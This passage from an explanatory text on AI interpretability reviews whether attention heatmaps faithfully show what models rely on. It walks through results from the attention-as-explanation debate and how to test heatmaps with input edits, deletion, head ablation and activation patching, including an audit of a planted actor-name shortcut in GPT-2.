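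Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the simpler network the new models' weights, this time from versions trained with a larger $\lambda$ on most of the tasks. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
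| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. That is a fair conclusion, but the LSTM had read the whole text before it set the weights, so they might also have passed on some information about the label, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

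The bottom row is stronger evidence against attention as explanation than Wiegreffe and Pinter allow. On IMDB, the altered LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905. It classified reviews as well as the original while attending to words that, taken alone, were worse evidence than all the words weighted equally. Wiegreffe and Pinter read this as a sign that the altered weights are not equally good explanations. But the model's heatmap would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know which words mattered, and they couldn't detect the problem from its accuracy. Ordinary training did not produce this model, so the result doesn't show that such maps are common. Other researchers have also trained models to give little attention to inputs that the models still use.

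### How far each premise holds

The uniqueness premise is too strong for some claims and about right for others. If a head read from a word, that remains true whatever other attention patterns would have produced. But if most other patterns would have led to the same answer, it is wrong to say that the model gave its answer because it attended to that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accept this. They write that the trained alternatives should give pause to anyone who wants one true and faithful account from attention, and they defend the value of Jain and Wallace's what-if approach for that purpose.

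"Attention is not not Explanation" adds that some writers use "explanation" for any plausible story about a decision. On that definition, an attention heatmap can explain a decision even if other stories also fit, and the proper test is to ask people whether the heatmap's story convinces them. But a convincing story would not help an auditor who wants to know whether a model follows a shortcut.

The premise that attention should agree with other measures of importance holds only if those measures are sound. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers argue about attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. One answer is that those methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six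 methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace these disagreements to hidden choices, such as what counts as the absence of a word, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

That study used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's τ. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.37 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.53. So attention and gradients, whose agreement on film reviews Jain and Wallace considered poor, may agree no less than the established methods Krishna and colleagues compared. The comparison is rough, because the models and tasks differ.

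This weakens the case against attention, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are good explanations. In Jain and Wallace's own models, gradients and removal did agree with each other better than either did with attention. Removing a word also tests directly whether the decision relies on it. The test has faults, such as missing the importance of a word that has a duplicate elsewhere in the text, but a low correlation with removal is still a sign that attention is a poor guide to what a decision relies on.

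### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two sides relied on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that if a model makes the same decision on the same text, it should have the same explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, two models with identical outputs but different attention maps would be evidence against attention as an explanation.

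The second assumption is doubtful. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. An LSTM trained to attend differently may likewise have learned another way of classifying reviews, and each model's map might accurately describe its own model. The experiment therefore can't show whether a particular map is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also note that every heatmap relies on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails in the parity task if the model has learned the true rule, because whether a given integer pushes the answer towards "odd" or "even" then depends on all the others. No integer has a fixed contribution that a heatmap could display.

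They consider it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will always disagree with the model on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. The 2019 results fit this approach well. Attention was a fair guide to which words indicated diabetes in patients who had it, but a nearly useless guide to which words distinguished baseball posts from hockey posts.

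A graded standard needs a threshold, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave its exact form to later work. The threshold should depend on how the explanation will be used. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended sentence affects the decision more often than removing a random one. That would justify looking at that sentence first, but not telling a patient that it decided the diagnosis.

### From recurrent networks to deep transformers

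The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer. Serrano and Smith note that they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, the two features that define a transformer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) similarly notes that the whole debate covered mainly classifiers, and extends the question to language models that generate text.

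Mixing is also a problem in transformers, because their earlier layers spread information between positions, as recurrence did in the LSTM. Abnar and Zuidema's layer-by-layer results fit what Serrano and Smith found.

Non-uniqueness also applies to transformers, probably more strongly. In the LSTM, everything the classifier received had passed through one attention row. A base-size Vision Transformer has 144 rows for the classification token alone, and information also passes through the residual stream. Changing one row may have no effect because other heads supply the same information. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than it was for the LSTM in 2019, and a single map describes a smaller part of the computation.

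Replacing attention weights is also more complicated in a transformer. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing the vectors. In a deep transformer, a change in layer 3 alters the vectors that later layers use to compute their weights. A researcher has to decide whether to let those later weights change or hold them fixed, and the two experiments measure different things.

The finding that equal weights do nearly as well probably does not carry over to transformers. An LSTM can move information between words without attention, but a transformer cannot. If every head in every layer used equal weights, each position would receive the same average of the whole text, and the model could no longer select which words inform which others. Some individual heads may still be dispensable.

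So none of the 2019 percentages apply to a current language model or image classifier. But *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports a result similar to those from 2019. Changing only how a model spread its attention over an image changed its answers, though an equally narrow pattern of attention in random places worked nearly as well as a meaningful one.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

By 2022 the literature was large enough for Bibal, Cardon and colleagues to write an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). The disagreement has since narrowed. Recent papers rarely claim that a heatmap proves what a model relied on, but they differ on how much it can show without further tests.

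Some researchers still treat attention as one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a legal case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument and holds that the attention scores over sentences "definitely provide some useful explanation". It tests this claim by removing the sentences with the highest scores and checking whether the predictions change. This test is informative if removing other sentences changes fewer predictions, the comparison that Serrano and Smith made.

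Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, redesign the transformer to make its attention easier to interpret. Their network classifies simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8-by-8 grid by temperature and electron density. It has only two attention layers, with one head each and no feed-forward layers between them, which removes much of the mixing that makes deep transformers hard to read. But they also built in a preference for nearby positions, so a map that shows local attention partly reflects that preference rather than the electrons.

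A middle position is to combine attention with other measures. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues for building attention weights into established explanation methods, and cites an earlier method that multiplies the weights by gradients. Serrano and Smith's results give this some support. When they ranked weights by the product of weight and gradient, they often had to remove the fewest to change the model's decision.

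*VAttnPO* (2026), which uses attention to train models that reason about images, describes attention as informative rather than arbitrary, but not as a causal explanation or a guarantee of correctness. In a pilot study, masking tokens with different attention ranks had different effects on the model's behaviour, even when the tokens' average positions were similar. This is evidence about rankings over many tokens, so a single heatmap could still be wrong.

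Other authors treat attention maps only as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) says that visualisation remains useful for suggesting what a model might be doing, but only an intervention can show which patterns drive its behaviour. Mondal and Jagtap consider raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation, but note that people still use it widely for debugging. They apply Jain and Wallace's findings directly to transformers, although those findings came from recurrent networks.

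New evidence for this stricter view comes from cases where the maps look the same although the outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a certain word. When the model had a strong tendency to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the model's attention if the model went on to use it and 0.012 if the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide one decisive head, but a reader could not have told from the averaged map whether the model had followed the instruction.

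Jain and Wallace found different attention maps with the same output, and *STAR* (2026) reports something similar in robot control. Its method alters a model's hidden vectors while the robot is working, but the maps from the late layers looked much the same with and without the change. So did the share of attention on the object the robot had to handle.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) gives an example of how persuasive a bad attention map can be. It describes models that assess pain from the faces of sheep and explain the result in words. The model with attention scored higher than its rival (0.578 against 0.524) and produced tidy maps and fluent sentences. Removing the attention component lowered the score by only 0.010, which the researchers could easily have attributed to redundancy. Only an intervention test revealed that the explanations were meaningless. The paper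 recommends making such tests routine wherever attention is presented as an explanation.

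## Experiments that show what a decision depends on

The test that exposed the sheep-pain explanations is one of several kinds of experiment in which a researcher changes something and observes the effect on the output. Changing or deleting part of the input shows what a decision relies on. Switching off an attention head, or copying in an activation from another run, shows which parts of the model transmit the input's effect to the output.

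### Changing the suspected feature

The most direct test of reliance is to edit only the suspected feature and run the model again. For example, to test whether a diagnosis relies on the hospital's marker on an X-ray, a researcher can replace it with another hospital's marker and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the diagnosis changes, it relied on the marker, regardless of which parts of the image the attention heads attended to.

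Two blog posts from June 2026 illustrate this with a toy task. *Attention is a learned pointer dereference* describes a transformer that receives a string of memory bits followed by an address and must output the bit stored at that address. If the memory is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the address means "third bit", the correct output is 1. In a small version of the task, one head at the output position put almost all its weight on the addressed bit, so the heatmap showed the lookup clearly.

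The second post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, reports that with a larger memory, the heatmap showed the final position barely concentrating on the correct bit for most addresses. Yet when the author flipped the addressed bit, the answer followed the new value about 99.5 per cent of the time. Flipping any other bit changed the answer about 0.5 per cent of the time.

The flips show that the answer almost never depends on any single bit other than the addressed cell. This is weaker than the post's conclusion that the model reads only that cell, because a model can read a bit without its answer depending on it. The posts are one author's work and have not been peer reviewed, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence about large models.

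It is harder to change only one thing in a real input. Replacing one actor's name with another in a film review may also change the number of tokens, the person's apparent gender or the kind of film the review seems to discuss. Researchers can check for such effects with a control edit of the same kind that doesn't involve the shortcut, such as swapping one neutral name for another. If the control edit changes just as many answers, the model is reacting to the edit itself.

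A null result can also mislead. If the marker and the shape of the image border both identify the hospital, changing only the marker may not change any diagnosis, even if the model relies on it. The researcher then has to change both cues together. Strong evidence elsewhere in the input can also hide the model's reliance on a cue, so the test should include borderline cases, where a shortcut is most likely to change the decision.

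It also helps to count how many individual answers change, because answers that go from wrong to right can cancel out those that go from right to wrong in the overall accuracy. This happened when Cheng and colleagues added worked examples to Llama 3.1-8B's prompts.

### Deleting and restoring regions

To make an edit, the researcher must know which feature to change. Deletion requires less prior knowledge, because the researcher can remove regions one after another, or in the order a heatmap ranks them, and measure how the output changes. In an insertion test, the researcher starts from a blurred or empty input and restores the highest-ranked regions first.

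Deletion and insertion tests can disagree because deletion shows whether the model needs a region when everything else is present, while insertion shows whether the region is enough when almost everything else is missing. Suppose a photograph contains two copies of a watermark, and either copy is enough to make a classifier answer "horse". Deleting one copy doesn't change the answer, so a deletion test suggests that neither matters. But restoring one copy to a blurred photograph brings the answer back.

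Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied both tests to several kinds of heatmap. All the results come from one model, Qwen-VL 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which answers questions about images. Shen measured how much probability the model still assigned to its own original answer as patches disappeared or returned. He rescaled this confidence, $c$, so that 1 stands for the intact image and 0 for the blurred one, and averaged it over the first part of the test:

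$$\text{AUC}(p) = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^p c(x)\,dx$$

Here $p$ is the share of patches deleted or restored. A good heatmap scores low on deletion, because confidence falls quickly, and high on insertion. The table gives the scores for the top 5, 15 and 30 per cent of patches, with one column for each kind of heatmap.

| Test | Raw attention, averaged over layers | Attention rollout | GLIMPSE | Maps made by people |
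|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 5% | 0.904 | 0.975 | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| Deletion, 15% | 0.813 | 0.945 | 0.718 | 0.707 |
| Deletion, 30% | 0.723 | 0.901 | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Insertion, 5% | 0.081 | −0.089 | 0.134 | 0.149 |
| Insertion, 15% | 0.115 | 0.032 | 0.276 | 0.344 |
| Insertion, 30% | 0.249 | 0.133 | 0.424 | 0.502 |

Raw attention scored better than rollout in every row, and GLIMPSE, which combines attention with gradients, scored better than both. Rollout's score of −0.089 means restoring its top patches made the model less confident, on average, than it was on the fully blurred image.

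Shen's comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't directly show whether raw attention is better than chance. A rough baseline is to assume that confidence changes linearly as patches are removed or restored, which would give scores of 0.975, 0.925 and 0.850 on deletion and 0.025, 0.075 and 0.150 on insertion. Raw attention does better than this baseline in all six rows, while rollout never does. Confidence seldom changes linearly, but rollout's weak result agrees with the AnswerMap tests, where it scored close to random deletion.

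The maps made by people scored best, so on ordinary questions about photographs the model mostly relied on the regions that people also consider relevant. The test did not include a planted shortcut, which should make a person's map differ from one that is faithful to the model.

Deletion's basic weakness is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on whole photographs may lose confidence in one with grey squares because its training data had no such squares, regardless of what they cover. The gap can also carry information, since blanking out exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a hole with the bird's outline.

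The same problem arises with text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* replaced prepositions with a newline character and measured the change in the probability of a later word. In OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, replacing the prepositions among the five preceding tokens lowered that probability by 0.064. In the control, replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it by 0.126, so the first result is not evidence that the model relies especially on prepositions.

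The order reversed over the 50 preceding tokens, where the drop was 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for content words. Only this second comparison supports a special role for prepositions. According to the paper, a newline is meaningful to some models, so part of the effect may come from the replacement.

A random deletion of the same size is therefore the minimum control. Repeating the test with a different filling, such as blur instead of grey, or with realistic content also helps show whether the conclusion depends on the filling. Muhumuza and Kalenzi used realistic content when they painted tissue over the text on X-rays.

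In models that take both images and text, deleting an image region can also fail to reveal that the model relied on it. A model asked what colour a ripe banana is can answer "yellow" with the banana deleted, because it can guess the answer from the question alone. The unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model used the image when the banana was there. A better test would be to show a photograph of an unripe banana and ask what colour the banana is, because its colour differs from the likely guess.

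### Switching off a head

Edits and deletions don't show how a feature affects the answer inside the model. A researcher can test whether a particular attention head matters by ablating it and running the same input again. If the answer changes, it depended on that head for that input. The result doesn't identify what information the head supplied, which may have come from any position the head attended to.

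Kadem and Zheng describe two common ways to ablate an attention head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many inputs.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters because later layers have adapted to the head's usual output. Suppose a head's output in some direction of the residual stream is always between 4.9 and 5.1, with an average of 5. Setting it to 0 gives the next layer a value that never occurred in training, so accuracy may collapse even though the head's output barely depends on the input. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes only the variation. This usually disrupts later layers less, though the average can also be an unusual value for a particular input.

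Backup heads create the opposite error, in which switching off a head that mattered has only a small effect. Backup heads contribute little in a normal run but take over when another head is missing. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score for "malignant" and a later head B adds nothing. With A switched off, B adds 2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5. A researcher might conclude that A had almost no role, although A supplied the whole 3 in the original run.

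Switching off A while holding B at its normal output reveals the full drop of 3, as does switching off both together. This is the relevant figure for explaining the original diagnosis. If the goal is to remove a shortcut by disabling A, the relevant figure is 0.5, because B will take over in practice too.

Language models often complete a sentence such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suspected a shortcut, in which attention in later layers promotes words associated with "fly" whether or not the sentence negates it. They investigated this using a milder form of ablation.

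Their ablation lets a position attend only to itself and to the first token, which usually acts as a sink. This stops the head from bringing in information from the rest of the text, but keeps its output closer to normal than setting it to zero would. Averaged over all heads and layers, the final token already gave these two positions between 64 and 80 per cent of its attention before the ablation.

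Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, with and without a negation. They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right word above the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For each model, they switched off attention from one layer through the last, tried different starting layers and reported the best result.

| Model | Without negation | With negation | With negation, late attention off |
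|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The ablation raised accuracy in all six models by 8 to 21 percentage points, to well above chance, whereas the parity ablation had raised it only to about chance. The earlier layers must therefore have held usable information about the negation, and later attention interfered with it. Accuracy on the prompts without negation had almost reached its normal level by the layer where the ablation began.

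Shifts in the model's preference also support this account. Adding the negation moved the preference in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of the pairs, though often not far enough to change the answer.

The gains would be somewhat smaller on new questions, because the best starting layer was chosen on the same questions used to measure them. The ablation shows that late attention pushes the model towards the wrong word, but not why. Word association is a plausible reason. It fits training snapshots of OLMo-2, in which accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. But about a third of the answers were still wrong after the ablation, so late attention can't be the only cause of the errors.

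A narrower ablation in Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the choice of layers matters. Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 raised accuracy. Switching it off in much later layers made little difference. Switching off layers 14 to 17 together could have partly cancelled the two effects, making attention look less important than it was.

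### Moving attention instead of removing it

If attention weights show what a model relies on, moving weight towards useful tokens should change its behaviour. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation. The hypothesis was that these tokens pass context from one to the next along a sentence, so extra attention to them should help a model keep track of earlier text.

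The intervention adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \delta f_j\right)$$

where $f_j$ is 1 for a function word and 0 for any other token. With $\delta = 2$, the average attention to function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are the 16 and 24 per cent increases in "attention mass" that the paper reports. They are relative increases at those positions, so the intervention did not move 16 to 24 per cent of all attention.

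GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Both LLaMA results come from only two seeds. The paper concludes that average attention mainly describes the computation and does not drive it.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers confirmed that attention increased at a distance of five tokens, but not at longer distances, where they most needed that confirmation to interpret the lack of an effect. They also applied the same intervention to every head. If a few heads use function words and the others need to read elsewhere, the benefits and harms could cancel out.

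The paper reports these results in percentage points of "degradation", which its methods section defines as the fall in attention with distance. If the same definition applies here, the experiment measured another property of the attention weights rather than whether the model's predictions improved.

A separate experiment in the paper did measure behaviour, by testing whether models could recall one of four invented facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. LLaMA-3.2-1B's attention also fell more steeply with distance, so its worse recall is what the fall in attention would predict, although the paper presents the result as the opposite. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether attention predicts recall.

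### Patching an activation

Patching can trace the route of one particular difference between two inputs. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a changed input, such as the same review with another actor's name.
3. Run the changed input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.

If the third run gives the original answer, the copied activation carried enough of the difference to restore it. The usual measure is the fraction of the effect that returns:

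$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

where $m$ can be a score, a probability or the accuracy over many inputs. For example, if a changed name lowers the score for "positive" from 6 to 2 and a patch brings it back to 5, the patch has restored three-quarters of the effect.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* reports an experiment on the pointer model that involved flipping the addressed bit and then restoring the residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The results traced the bit's value from its memory cell to the output position over several layers, a route the attention maps had not shown. The post also reports that the data contradicted two hypotheses, first that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and then that the heads divide the addresses among themselves.

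Patching uses activations from a real run, which makes them less artificial than zeros. But it inserts them into a different run, and the combination may still be unnatural. The two inputs also have to line up token by token, so a two-token name needs a two-token replacement.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a patch removes one activation and adds another, and either change may cause the result. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a negated question by a margin of 2, of which one head contributes 1. In the run without the negation, the same head contributes 3 towards the other answer. Patching that output into the negated run changes the margin from 2 to −2 and reverses the answer. Only removing the head's contribution would leave a margin of 1, and the model would still prefer the right answer.

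The reversal therefore shows that the head can carry a signal strong enough to change the answer, but not that the model needed the head to answer correctly. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues used ablation alongside patching, and they identified the same middle layers with both methods.

### An actor's name in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) applied several of these tests to one planted shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which an actor's name predicted the label. The shortcut appeared in only 72 of 24,862 reviews, or about 0.3 per cent. One passage of the paper mistakenly gives 0.03 per cent, but the count and another passage both support the higher figure.

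The researchers first changed the name and checked the classifier's accuracy, which established that the classifier relied on the name. They then looked for the components responsible. Head 11.2, in the last of GPT-2's twelve layers (counting from 0), attended more to the name, so in this case a last-layer heatmap highlighted the word the classifier relied on.

Patching showed that the effect passed through early feed-forward layers as well as the head. Attention heatmaps do not show those layers. The early layers plausibly turn the name into something close to a label, which head 11.2 later copies to the position where the model gives its answer.

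Together, these components restored 57 per cent of the accuracy change on positive reviews and 69 per cent on negative ones. If a name swap had lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, restoring 57 per cent would recover 11.4 points. The circuit therefore explains more than half of the effect in both groups, but a substantial part must depend on components outside it.

Eshuijs and colleagues also propose head-based token attribution as a way to find such shortcuts. It multiplies the attention weight on a token by how strongly the head's output from that token favours one label over the other. This is essentially the contribution to the score worked out earlier for a single head, with the direction $u$ now separating "positive" from "negative". An actor's name can therefore get a higher attribution than a full stop with a larger attention weight, because the head passes on little from the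 full stop that favours either label.

Contribution weights make a similar correction, but they compare each token with the layer's output. This method compares each token with the labels, so it is better suited to finding what pushes a classifier towards an answer. Its score for a position still reflects everything stored there. By layer 11, the vector at an actor's name can include information from earlier words, so swapping the name is necessary to confirm that a high attribution comes from the name itself.

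The researchers then switched off the heads that the method had identified, which reduced the accuracy lost to the shortcut from about 30 percentage points to about 6. This is strong evidence that the selected heads were responsible for most of the harmful effect. The intervention is also useful in practice because the model needed no retraining.

The result comes from switching off a set of heads, so it doesn't show what switching off head 11.2 alone would do. The most important heads also varied between training runs, so an auditor can't assume that head 11.2 will be important in another model trained on the same reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for a missing one. This matters less for head 11.2 than for the earlier heads in the set, because only the final feed-forward part comes after it.

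### What to do with two heatmaps

Suppose a reader has heatmaps from two chest X-ray classifiers. One heatmap is bright over a hospital's marker in the corner, and the other is bright over the lungs. The reader suspects that the first model learned a shortcut.

The first test to run on both models is changing the input. It uses a few hundred X-rays that neither model saw in training, with two edited copies of each. In one copy, the marker points to the other diagnosis. The other copy has a control edit of the same size that carries no such information, such as a change to a harmless label elsewhere in the image. The results to record are how many diagnoses change and how many of those move towards the diagnosis that the marker suggests.

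| Suspected model | Comparison model | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Often follows the marker, rarely changes under the control edit | Rarely changes | The suspicion is confirmed, and the comparison model does not share the shortcut |
| Often follows the marker, rarely changes under the control edit | Also follows the marker | Both models rely on the marker, so the second is not a healthy baseline |
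| Rarely changes under either edit | Rarely changes under either edit | The test found no reliance on the marker in either model |
| Changes often under both edits | Any result | The editing disturbs the suspected model, and the test needs more realistic edits |

If the answers follow the marker, the model relies on it, even if the heatmap is dark there. If the answers don't follow it, a bright spot there shows only that some attention head attended to the marker.

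A result in the third row refutes the suspicion only to the extent that the test could have detected the effect. If no diagnosis changes in 300 X-rays, the true rate of changed diagnoses is probably below 1 per cent for X-rays of that kind. With only 20 X-rays, it could be as high as 14 per cent. The test should include patients with mild or ambiguous disease, and it should change any other cue that identifies the hospital at the same time as the marker. Even then, the result rules out only this shortcut.

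Deletion is the better starting point when the reader can't edit the feature realistically or doesn't know what in the bright region could matter. The reader can remove the region, compare the effect with that of removing random regions of the same size, and repeat the test with a different fill for the removed area. If removing the bright region has a clearly larger effect, something in it matters. That could be part of a lung rather than the marker, so the reader should edit the marker itself as soon as that is possible.

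Ablation and patching are worth the extra work once the input test has confirmed the shortcut and someone wants to locate or repair it. The original and edited X-rays already form the pairs that patching needs. Restoring the residual stream at one layer and position at a time shows roughly where the shortcut information travels through the model. Patching individual attention heads and feed-forward layers can then narrow this down.

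If the reader then switches off the heads on that route, the control is to switch off the same number of random heads from the same layers. The repair has worked if the diagnoses no longer follow the marker and accuracy on ordinary X-rays stays about the same. If the diagnoses still follow the marker, the information is reaching the classifier by another route, perhaps through a backup head or a feed-forward layer.
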